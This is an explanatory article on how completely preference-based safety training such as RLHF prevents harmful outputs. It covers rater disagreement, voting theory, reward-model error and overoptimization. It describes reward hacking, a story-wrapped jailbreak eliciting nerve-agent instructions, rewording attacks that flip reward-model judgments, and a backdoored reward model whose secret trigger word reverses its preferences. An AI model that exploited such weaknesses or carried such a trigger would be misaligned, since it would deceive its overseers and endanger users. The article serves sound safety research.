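# How completely preference-based safety training prevents harmful model outputs

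## How human judgments of harm become training

Preference-based safety training makes a language model more likely to give answers that raters judge to be safer. The raters can be people or other AI models. Developers need a method like this because a language model that has had only its first stage of training will continue almost any text, and some continuations insult the reader or help someone commit a crime.

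The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models around 2019. OpenAI made it famous with ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use RLHF for safety, and also to shape a model's tone, its formatting and how well it follows instructions.

Every version of this training aims to teach the model a harm standard, which is the judgment of what counts as harmful that developers want it to learn, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training approximates that standard from examples. How close it comes depends on each step between a rater's judgment and the finished model, and on what "complete" prevention means, which can reasonably be defined in at least four ways.

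### From two answers to a trained model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which here means a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

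The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026). In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good sample answers so that it learns the question-and-answer format.

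Raters then compare answers to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising, giving a reason and naming a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The rater picks the polite one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make one item of preference data.

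In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected safety ratings by asking crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies, for instance by seeking help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Conversations collected this way became more harmful as they went on. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers thought it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

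People cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would choose. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

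Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the polite answer a 2 and the curt answer a 0. The formula then gives a probability of about 88% that a rater prefers the polite one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the polite answer, the penalty is 0.13, but it would be 2.13 if the two scores were swapped.

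One way to derive the formula is to assume that each answer has a true score, that a rater perceives this score with some random error, and that the rater picks whichever answer seems better. This derivation treats disagreement among raters as more of the same random error.

Predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural point where harmless ends and harmful begins. If both answers to a prompt are dangerous, one is still preferred over the other.

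In the last step the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that scored well. The quantity it tries to maximise is

(average reward of the policy's answers) − λ × D(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model it started from. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions have drifted apart. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each answer, and average that over the answers the new policy gives. The weight λ sets how much drift costs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a penalty of this form to keep the trained model from moving too far from the original.

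The student's email illustrates the trade-off. Suppose those two answers are the only ones possible, the starting model gives the polite one 30% of the time, the polite answer scores 2 and the other scores 0, and λ is 1. Leaving the model unchanged yields a value of 0.60. Always giving the polite answer yields the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.20 for drifting from the starting model, or 0.80. The best policy gives the polite answer 76% of the time and has a value of 1.07. It therefore still gives the answer the rater rejected 24% of the time, down from 70%.

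OpenAI hired 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step. The prompts in that last set had no human labels, so the contractors' judgments of harm could reach the model in that step only through the reward model. When the prompt asked for a respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model it came from.

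Two variations are common. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. AI feedback from written principles keeps human raters for helpfulness but has a language model use a short list of rules to choose the less harmful answer. Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022).

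Developers use AI models to label preferences partly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. He also says that preference training is now one part of a longer process. Leading models go through many rounds of it, mixed with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and their developers publish few details.

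### Why developers ask raters at all

No one has written a rule that identifies harm in every text. A list of forbidden words would block a nurse's question about overdoses and let through a politely worded threat. Filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data has the same problem. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a Georgetown University primer, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) point out that meaning and harm both depend on context. They cite a study in which filtering made a model less likely to generate harmful text but also worse on standard benchmarks.

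People can often tell which of two answers is worse without being able to state the rule they applied. In the crowdworker study, Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to help most with judgments like these, which people make easily but which are hard to formalize. They did not define "harmless" for their crowdworkers and mostly let them interpret the word themselves.

This method is convenient, but it leaves the standard for harm implicit. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to broader human values. No one can recover the standard by reading the data, either. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that no one can feasibly summarise their combined effect.

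Tens of thousands of comparisons is also a small number relative to the prompts that the training has to cover. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^51 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any set of comparisons that people could make, so the reward model and the policy have to extrapolate to prompts that the comparisons don't include.

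### Four senses of completeness

Whether safety training is "complete" depends on what it is supposed to guarantee. Let h(x) be the total probability that a model assigns to harmful answers given input x. The harm standard determines which answers count as harmful, so any ambiguity in that standard carries over to each definition below.

1. Absolute completeness: the model gives no harmful output on any input. In symbols, h(x) = 0 for every x.
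2. Worst-case completeness: on every input, the probability of a harmful output stays below a stated bound. In symbols, h(x) < ε for every x.
3. Average completeness: over a stated mix of inputs, the average of h(x) stays below a stated bound.
4. Cost completeness: failures may exist, but finding one costs an attacker more than a stated amount of money, time or attempts.

Absolute completeness is easy to achieve if the model doesn't have to be useful. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues observe in *Constitutional AI*, completely useless. Any claim of completeness should therefore be reported with the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model declines harmless requests. For models that people would want to use, Ji and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced controls cannot guarantee the absence of undesirable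 output. They suggest that success may be a matter of how often a model fails, which is average completeness, and that it frequently depends on how dedicated the user is to making it fail, which is close to cost completeness.

A model with worst-case completeness also has average completeness at the same bound, whatever the mix of inputs, but the reverse does not hold. In a hypothetical example, a developer cares about a mix of one million equally common prompts. On 999,999 of them, the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million. The remaining prompt wraps a dangerous request in an unusual story and gets a harmful answer nine times out of ten. The average chance across the mix is about 1.9 in a million, so the model has average completeness at a bound of one in 100,000. It does not have worst-case completeness at that bound, because the chance of a harmful answer to the story prompt is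 90,000 times the bound.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because a random sample of 10,000 prompts from the mix has a 1% chance of containing the bad one. But a user who comes across that prompt can send it repeatedly and get a harmful output 90% of the time.

Cost completeness measures how hard it is to find a prompt that produces harmful output. It is the only one of the four definitions that involves an attacker. It can change even when the model doesn't, because once somebody publishes a working prompt, the next person can use it with almost no effort.

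### Where gaps can enter

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the failures of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if it calls for a different method or an additional safeguard, though they acknowledge that the

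distinction is not sharp. When they wrote the survey, RLHF was the main way of tuning a chatbot and AI raters were less common than they are now. The division by step has held up better than some of the detail, since an AI rater can misjudge an answer at the same step as a person can.

Raters give wrong feedback when they do not notice harm. The survey cites a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit. The survey classifies this problem as fundamental because it gets worse as models take on work that raters cannot easily check.

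Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose raters always value one type of answer at 1. A second type is worth 10, but raters notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the second has a higher average rating (4 versus 1). Similarly, raters can prefer an answer with a rare but severe danger that most of them overlook to one with a mild rudeness that all of them see.

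A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is right, because many scoring rules fit the same choices. If the safer answers in the data also tended to be apologetic, a rule that rewards apologies will fit quite well. Training then moves the policy towards whatever that rule scores highly. Casper and colleagues note that without the divergence penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense. They also raise the more basic objection that one reward function cannot represent many people who want different things.

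Finally, the policy can fail even if the rewards were perfect. One reason is that the inputs it meets in use differ from those it met in training, which the survey classes as a fundamental problem. The survey also lists a tractable problem, that a policy can do well across a wide range of situations and still fail when someone searches for its weak points. Game-playing systems that beat humans have lost badly to opponents built to exploit them. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. The prompt with the unusual story is an example, and good average performance is only weak evidence that a model has no such weakness.

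Mistakes in the feedback are harder to catch than gaps at the policy step, which anyone can see by finding the right input and reading the answer. Developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results, but the reward model was also trained on human approval. Casper and colleagues warn that failures in training and evaluation will therefore tend to coincide. If raters overlooked a kind of harm in the training data, they are likely to overlook it again in the test, making the measured failure rate too low.

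## Whose judgment of harm the data record

A reward model learns to predict the choices of particular raters, who do not all apply the same harm standard. Averaging many people's measurements of a table tends to bring the result closer to its true length, but there may be no correct answer for an average to approach when people judge whether an assistant should write a cruel joke about a politician. In that case, collecting more comparisons brings the reward model closer to a summary of what these raters would choose. That summary depends on who the raters are, what question they answer and how the developer combines their answers.

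The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of standard. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. All raters agree that 20 are harmful, and 30% of raters call another 100 harmful. By majority vote, the model fails 2% of the time. If the developer counts every answer that at least 30% of raters call harmful, it fails 12% of the time.

### Where raters disagree

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark for which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. The researchers started with 5,692 prompts on risky topics and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). In one example, the benign version asks how a lock works, and the harmful one asks how to pick a house lock without leaving a trace.

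A selection algorithm then chose the final 150, with a target of 64% at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 1% at each end of the scale. The raters all lived in the United States. They imagined that an assistant had given a helpful and accurate reply to each prompt, and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100.

Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about what the academic literature documents about self-harm incidents, which either a researcher or someone in danger might ask. Because the benchmark oversamples borderline prompts by design, it shows where disagreement is concentrated but not how common it is in ordinary use.

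Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm involved, explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. Prompts that involved crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm got lower ones. The raters' own traits, including age, politics, education and moral values, explained only about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and male, liberal or more educated raters tended to give lower ones. Traits explained such a small share partly because of the study's design, since most of the variation comes from differences between prompts.

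Li and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Some models received only the prompt, while others also received ratings of the remaining 100 prompts, either the group's averages or that person's own.

| Predictor | Ratings it saw | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 39 |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no label | none | 40 |
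| WildGuard, probability | none | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | group averages | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | the person's own | 20 |

WildGuard, a model that developers use to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, was slightly worse than random guessing at predicting individual people's harm ratings. Its yes-or-no labels can only predict 0 or 100, which produces large errors on borderline prompts. Giving GPT-4.1 group averages barely improved its predictions, but giving it the person's own ratings cut its error by about a quarter. People therefore have individual standards that are regular enough for a model to learn, and averaging hides them. Even the personalized predictions were still off by 20 points, and GPT-5 did no better.

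Two earlier datasets also recorded who gave each safety rating. For the larger version of DICES (2023), 119 raters in the United States and India judged 990 chatbot conversations, with about 52 ratings per conversation. PRISM (2024) covers some 1,300 people from more than ten countries, but they rated their own conversations, so it is less useful for comparing how different people judge the same answer. Unlike PluriHarms, neither dataset was built around contested cases.

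### Raters who are missing from the pool

Most safety datasets do not record enough about their raters to show whose judgment of harm they reflect. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets, including DICES and PRISM, with both demographic and geographic information about raters.

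The researchers grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones, using a map based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics. The effect was usually small. Cultural zone accounted for 1% to 7% of the remaining differences between raters in five of those six datasets, and about 19% in the sixth.

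Raters from different cultures can disagree sharply about particular items even when the overall effects are small. To find these items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and estimated how likely a majority of raters in each was to call an item unsafe. They called an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe and the majorities in the other three would probably judge it safe. About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets, and about 3% met a stricter one. One culturally sensitive item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

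These percentages are rough, since a quadrant needed only three ratings to count and the definition leaves out items that split the quadrants two against two. Still, a developer who recruited raters from only one quadrant could record items on which the quadrants disagree as safe, and could not detect the mistake from the data.

AI raters are not yet an easy substitute. The researchers tested whether four fairly small language models could predict each quadrant's verdict. On the only text dataset tested that covered all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

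### Ratings that depend on the wording and the question

Some disagreement comes from individual raters' inconsistency rather than from different values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PluriHarms and PRISM where one person had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. One PRISM rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

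The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms also consists mostly of borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority, so removing these raters would probably change a smaller share of labels on ordinary requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

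Asking the same people several times can improve the data by averaging out unstable answers, but it will not resolve disagreements between people who hold different values.

Instructions also affect the standard of harm that raters apply. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments from a group of 637 people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. Raters thought the images would harm other people more than themselves. They also objected to problems outside the task's harm categories, such as frightening distortions in faces. The guidelines influenced which images they flagged. Text raters face a similar ambiguity if nobody tells them whether "harmful" means harmful to them or to someone else.

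A larger mismatch arises when developers treat raters' choice of the better answer as a judgment of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two kinds of judgment in medicine. At least 736 clinicians from about 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models. They also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure.

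GPT-OSS 120B, the model that clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last in preference, failed in 6.8%. Elhassan and colleagues caution against using these figures to compare the models directly, because the models did not face the same tasks. For instance, models that can read images more often got difficult cases such as heart tracings.

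The roughly 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician scored both answers avoid that problem. The preferred answer was more harmless than the rejected one in 54% of them, equally harmless in 42% and less harmless in only 4%. Clinicians therefore rarely preferred the more dangerous answer, but in nearly half the cases the answer they preferred was no safer than the other.

Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The study classes the first three as surface features, which is debatable for completeness, since a medical answer that omits a warning may be dangerous.

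Developers can reduce this mismatch by asking about safety separately. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Three models trained on the separate judgments beat their original versions on harmlessness in 87% to 94% of comparisons. With a single combined judgment, the range was 86% to 89%. Asking separately makes the standard clearer but no more representative, since a team of about 28 people did the human part of the labelling.

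### What happens when developers combine the judgments

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 30% think A is harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap d between the two scores that minimises the average penalty:

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

The penalty is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

in A's favour. The reward model would learn exactly the same gap if nobody thought A harmful and every rater was merely undecided, picking A seven times out of ten. The minority's standard has left no trace in the scores.

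Reinforcement learning can then magnify the majority's advantage. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. If the drift penalty λ is 1, the best policy gives A 70% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time, so nearly every user gets the answer that 30% of raters consider harmful. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn about this amplification in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also point out that many developers reduce the labels to a majority vote before training, which makes a 51% majority look the same as a unanimous one.

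With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers the raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways not included in the reward model's inputs, training of this kind ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an answer's score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The ranking matches the Borda count exactly only with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

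Suppose raters compare a full answer, a partial answer with a warning, and a refusal, and 70% of them rank the three in that order. The other 30% think the full answer is harmful, so they rank the partial answer first, the refusal second, and the full answer last. The full answer wins 70% of its comparisons with each alternative. The partial answer wins 30% of its comparisons with the full answer and all of its comparisons with the refusal, for an average of 65%, so the full answer ranks first.

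Now the developer adds another refusal with slightly different wording. B always beats that one too, so B's average rises to 77%. A still averages 70% and falls to second place, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues regard near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which often express the same answer in many ways.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red gets the highest score even though most people prefer blue. Whether this is a flaw depends on the developer's aim. The rule tends to favour compromises over divisive answers, which might suit a developer who wants to avoid answers that a large minority considers harmful.

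### Why no voting rule settles the matter

A developer might hope to find a better rule that avoids all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that this is impossible under certain assumptions. There must be at least three options and a finite group of at least two voters, each of whom ranks all the options. The rule must turn every possible combination of their rankings into one group ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

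- If every voter ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the outcome.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies these conditions but may not produce a ranking. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates the second condition, which is why the extra refusal could change the order of A and B.

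The theorem limits the developer less when its assumptions fail. If raters choose only between "harmful" and "not harmful", majority voting meets every condition, although the developer still has to decide whether a majority is the right threshold. Majority voting also avoids cycles if raters differ only in how strict they want answers to be and prefer answers closer to their own ideal. If raters score how strongly they feel, the developer can use other rules to combine their judgments, but has to assume that a score of 80 means the same thing from each rater.

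A developer can also give up the single ranking and have the model choose among the answers with fixed probabilities, but some users would then get answers that a majority likes less than another available answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that training separately for different groups changes who votes but does not by itself fix the problems of combining votes.

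Arrow's result still leaves some rules better than others, but developers have to decide which condition matters least to them. Many do this without noticing when they adopt the standard formula.

### What survives when raters agree

A reward model can still learn a standard that all its raters share, and people appear to agree much more about the gravest harms. To check their raters, Li and colleagues added three unambiguously harmful prompts and three benign ones to the PluriHarms task. The average rating was 92 for the harmful prompts and 7 for the benign ones. That gap is very large, though the evidence is limited to six prompts and 100 Americans.

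A theorem from May 2026 shows how such a consensus can survive in data from people who disagree about other things. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider sequences of L actions. Each rater has a personal reward for each action, and all raters share a penalty K for any unsafe action. If every personal reward is between −M and M, a rater's personal totals for two sequences can differ by at most 2LM. If K is larger than that, every rater prefers a safe sequence to an unsafe one. With ten actions and personal rewards between −1 and 1, for example, K has to be more than 20.

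Every rater then prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from this crowd also scores every safe sequence above every unsafe one. The Borda count helps to explain why. If everyone prefers X to Y, X does at least as well as Y against any third option and beats Y directly. X therefore wins a larger share of its comparisons, however much the raters disagree about the other options.

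The assumptions are demanding because raters must agree about which actions are unsafe, and their choices must reflect the shared penalty. Lin and Brown's training method became less safe when they randomly reversed some labels. They tested their ideas mainly on simulated robots, and on a toy language task with one question and three types of answer. A real reward model is also trained on finite data and cannot score every answer independently, so it can misrank answers even where all raters agree.

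Lin and Brown also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward follows that group's order exactly. For three possible answers, any share above two-thirds is enough, and for four, any share above three-quarters. This matches the earlier example, in which the learned reward followed the 70% majority's order with three answers but not with four. When one group has a large majority, the learned reward still keeps the standard that the groups share, but it may lose objections that only the minority holds.

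### Which gaps disagreement explains

Disagreement about what is harmful explains many disputed outputs on borderline requests. If a model answers a question about self-harm research, some people will consider the answer harmful, while others would have considered a refusal the mistake. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters will not settle this, but using different raters or combining their views differently could change what the model does. For the same reason, a model may miss a harm that is obvious in one culture if nobody from that culture rated the data.

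When a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent because the user placed the request inside a story, the cause is more likely an error by the raters or in the reward model or policy than a difference in values. Nearly all raters would call those instructions harmful if they saw them without the story and understood what they were for.

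## Where the reward model departs from its raters

Even if all raters applied the same harm standard and never made a mistake, a reward model trained on their choices could still misjudge answers, because it has to extrapolate from a limited number of comparisons. Developers usually test it on comparisons kept out of training. Its test accuracy is the share of these in which it gives the higher score to the answer the raters preferred.

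A reward model's test accuracy measures how well its scores match raters' preferences on answers like those in its data. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, which may be of a kind that was rare in that data.

### A small error with a large cost

A hypothetical reward model gives exactly the right score to 99.9% of the answers in its data. The other 0.1% are harmful answers of one unusual type, which it scores +1 although their true value is −1. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which looks excellent.

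If the reward model scores a harmful answer at 1 when its true value is −1, and correctly scores the best safe answer at 0.8, a policy that maximises the learned score will always give the harmful answer. This loses 1.8 in true value compared with giving the safe answer.

Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this. If the developer draws pairs of answers at random from the same data, only about 0.2% of them include the harmful type, so test accuracy is at least 99.8% and the few failures look like labelling mistakes.

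In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error–regret mismatch. Regret is the true reward that a policy misses out on, which they put on a scale from 0 to 1:

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, and J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could get. If −1 is the lowest possible value in the example, the policy's regret is 1.8 / 1.8 = 1, the worst possible. To put the reward model's error on a similar scale, the researchers divide it by the range of the true reward, which gives 0.002 / 1.8, or about 0.001, in the example.

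### What a low error guarantees

Fluri and colleagues first prove that if every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the training data, a low enough average error keeps regret below any limit the developer chooses. A large mistake on any answer raises the average, so a reward model with an average error close enough to zero must be nearly right on every answer.

How low the error has to be depends on the rarest answer. If that answer makes up a share p of the data and the developer wants regret below L, the error that they prove sufficient is at most

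p × L / √2

In the example, the rarest answer makes up one thousandth of the data (p = 0.001), so to keep regret below 0.1, the error would have to be under 0.00007, about 16 times lower than the actual error. If the rarest answer made up one billionth of the data, the error would have to be under 0.00000000007. Real language models can give far rarer answers than that, and the researchers show that no proof could relax the requirement by more than a factor of √2.

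The negative result starts from an error that the developer can reach in practice. If all the answers a bad policy gives together make up a smaller share of the data than this error, a reward model can stay within the error and still give that policy the highest reward. It only has to score those few answers very highly and be right about everything else, as in the example.

With enough different bad policies, no choice of training data is safe. At an error of 1%, 100 bad policies that have no answers in common are enough. Together their answers can't make up more than 100% of the data, so at least one policy's answers make up 1% or less. In a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri argues that chatbots may well be in this position, because the same harmful content can appear in many languages and styles. A person who recognises the harm in one style would usually recognise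 it in another, but a reward model has to learn to.

The drift penalty offers limited protection. With it, a low enough reward-model error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting model, as long as the starting model was not already the best possible under the penalty. But Fluri and colleagues also prove that RLHF with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, trained on comparisons sampled from the starting model, can still produce a policy with high regret if the starting model is unlikely enough to give some bad answer to each prompt.

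This happens because the penalty grows slowly as answers become rarer. If the policy always gives an answer that originally had probability p, the penalty is λ × ln(1/p), where λ is the penalty's weight. For a one-in-a-million answer and a λ of 0.1, that is only 1.4 points of reward. The Bradley–Terry formula puts no upper limit on scores, so the reward model's error on an answer that almost never appears in the data can easily exceed this penalty.

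Suppose the starting model in the example gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the best safe answer otherwise. The best policy under the learned scores gives the harmful answer 0.7% of the time with a λ of 0.1 and 96% of the time with a λ of 0.02. The stronger penalty prevents most of the increase, but training still makes the harmful answer seven times as common. Training with correct scores would have almost eliminated it.

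These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward model can fit the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri notes that neural networks often do much better than the worst case, and that it is still unclear how many real failures have this cause. He describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### What happens when optimization goes too far

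Experiments show a less extreme version of the problem. As a policy's score from the reward model rises, its true quality improves at first, then levels off and can fall. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

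For best-of-n sampling, the true gain closely followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. The researchers fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, with ln d in place of the second d.

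Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mostly because the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because if each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always improve true quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

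Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The drift penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the true quality the policy reached at a given distance from its starting model, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

A study from September 2026 suggests that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true reward of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from training can't exceed

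σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence the developer allows, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 300,000 to 30 million raises the limit from 5.2 to 6.0 standard deviations.

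Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the truth. The best gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They have not yet tested the pattern with human raters or full policy training. The formula also describes average reward, which can keep rising while a rare and dangerous type of answer remains.

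Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in direct preference optimization, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the earlier example of a rule that rewards apologies. A reward model came to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

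### Scores that change with the wording

A reward model that had learned the raters' standard would give similar scores to answers that mean the same thing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ETH Zurich, May 2026) tested this using 2,312 pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowdworker data on harmlessness.

The researchers began with the pairs of answers that each reward model got right and tried to reverse its choice. In one test, they found the words with the most influence on the scores and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds. In another, they added a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be harmful, and a sentence to the worse answer calling it safe. The table shows the share of all pairs that each reward model got right before and after these changes.

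| Reward model | Original pairs | After rewording | After added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 62% | 37% | 40% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 64% | 40% | 43% |
| Beaver 7B | 53% | 25% | 13% |
| Poisoned-Reward 7B | 74% | 51% | 54% |

The two Skywork models are among the best open reward models, and Beaver had special safety training. Other researchers had corrupted 10% of the fourth model's training data so that a secret word in the prompt would reverse its preferences. When the ETH team added that word, the model reversed its ranking on 92.5% of the pairs it had ranked correctly without it.

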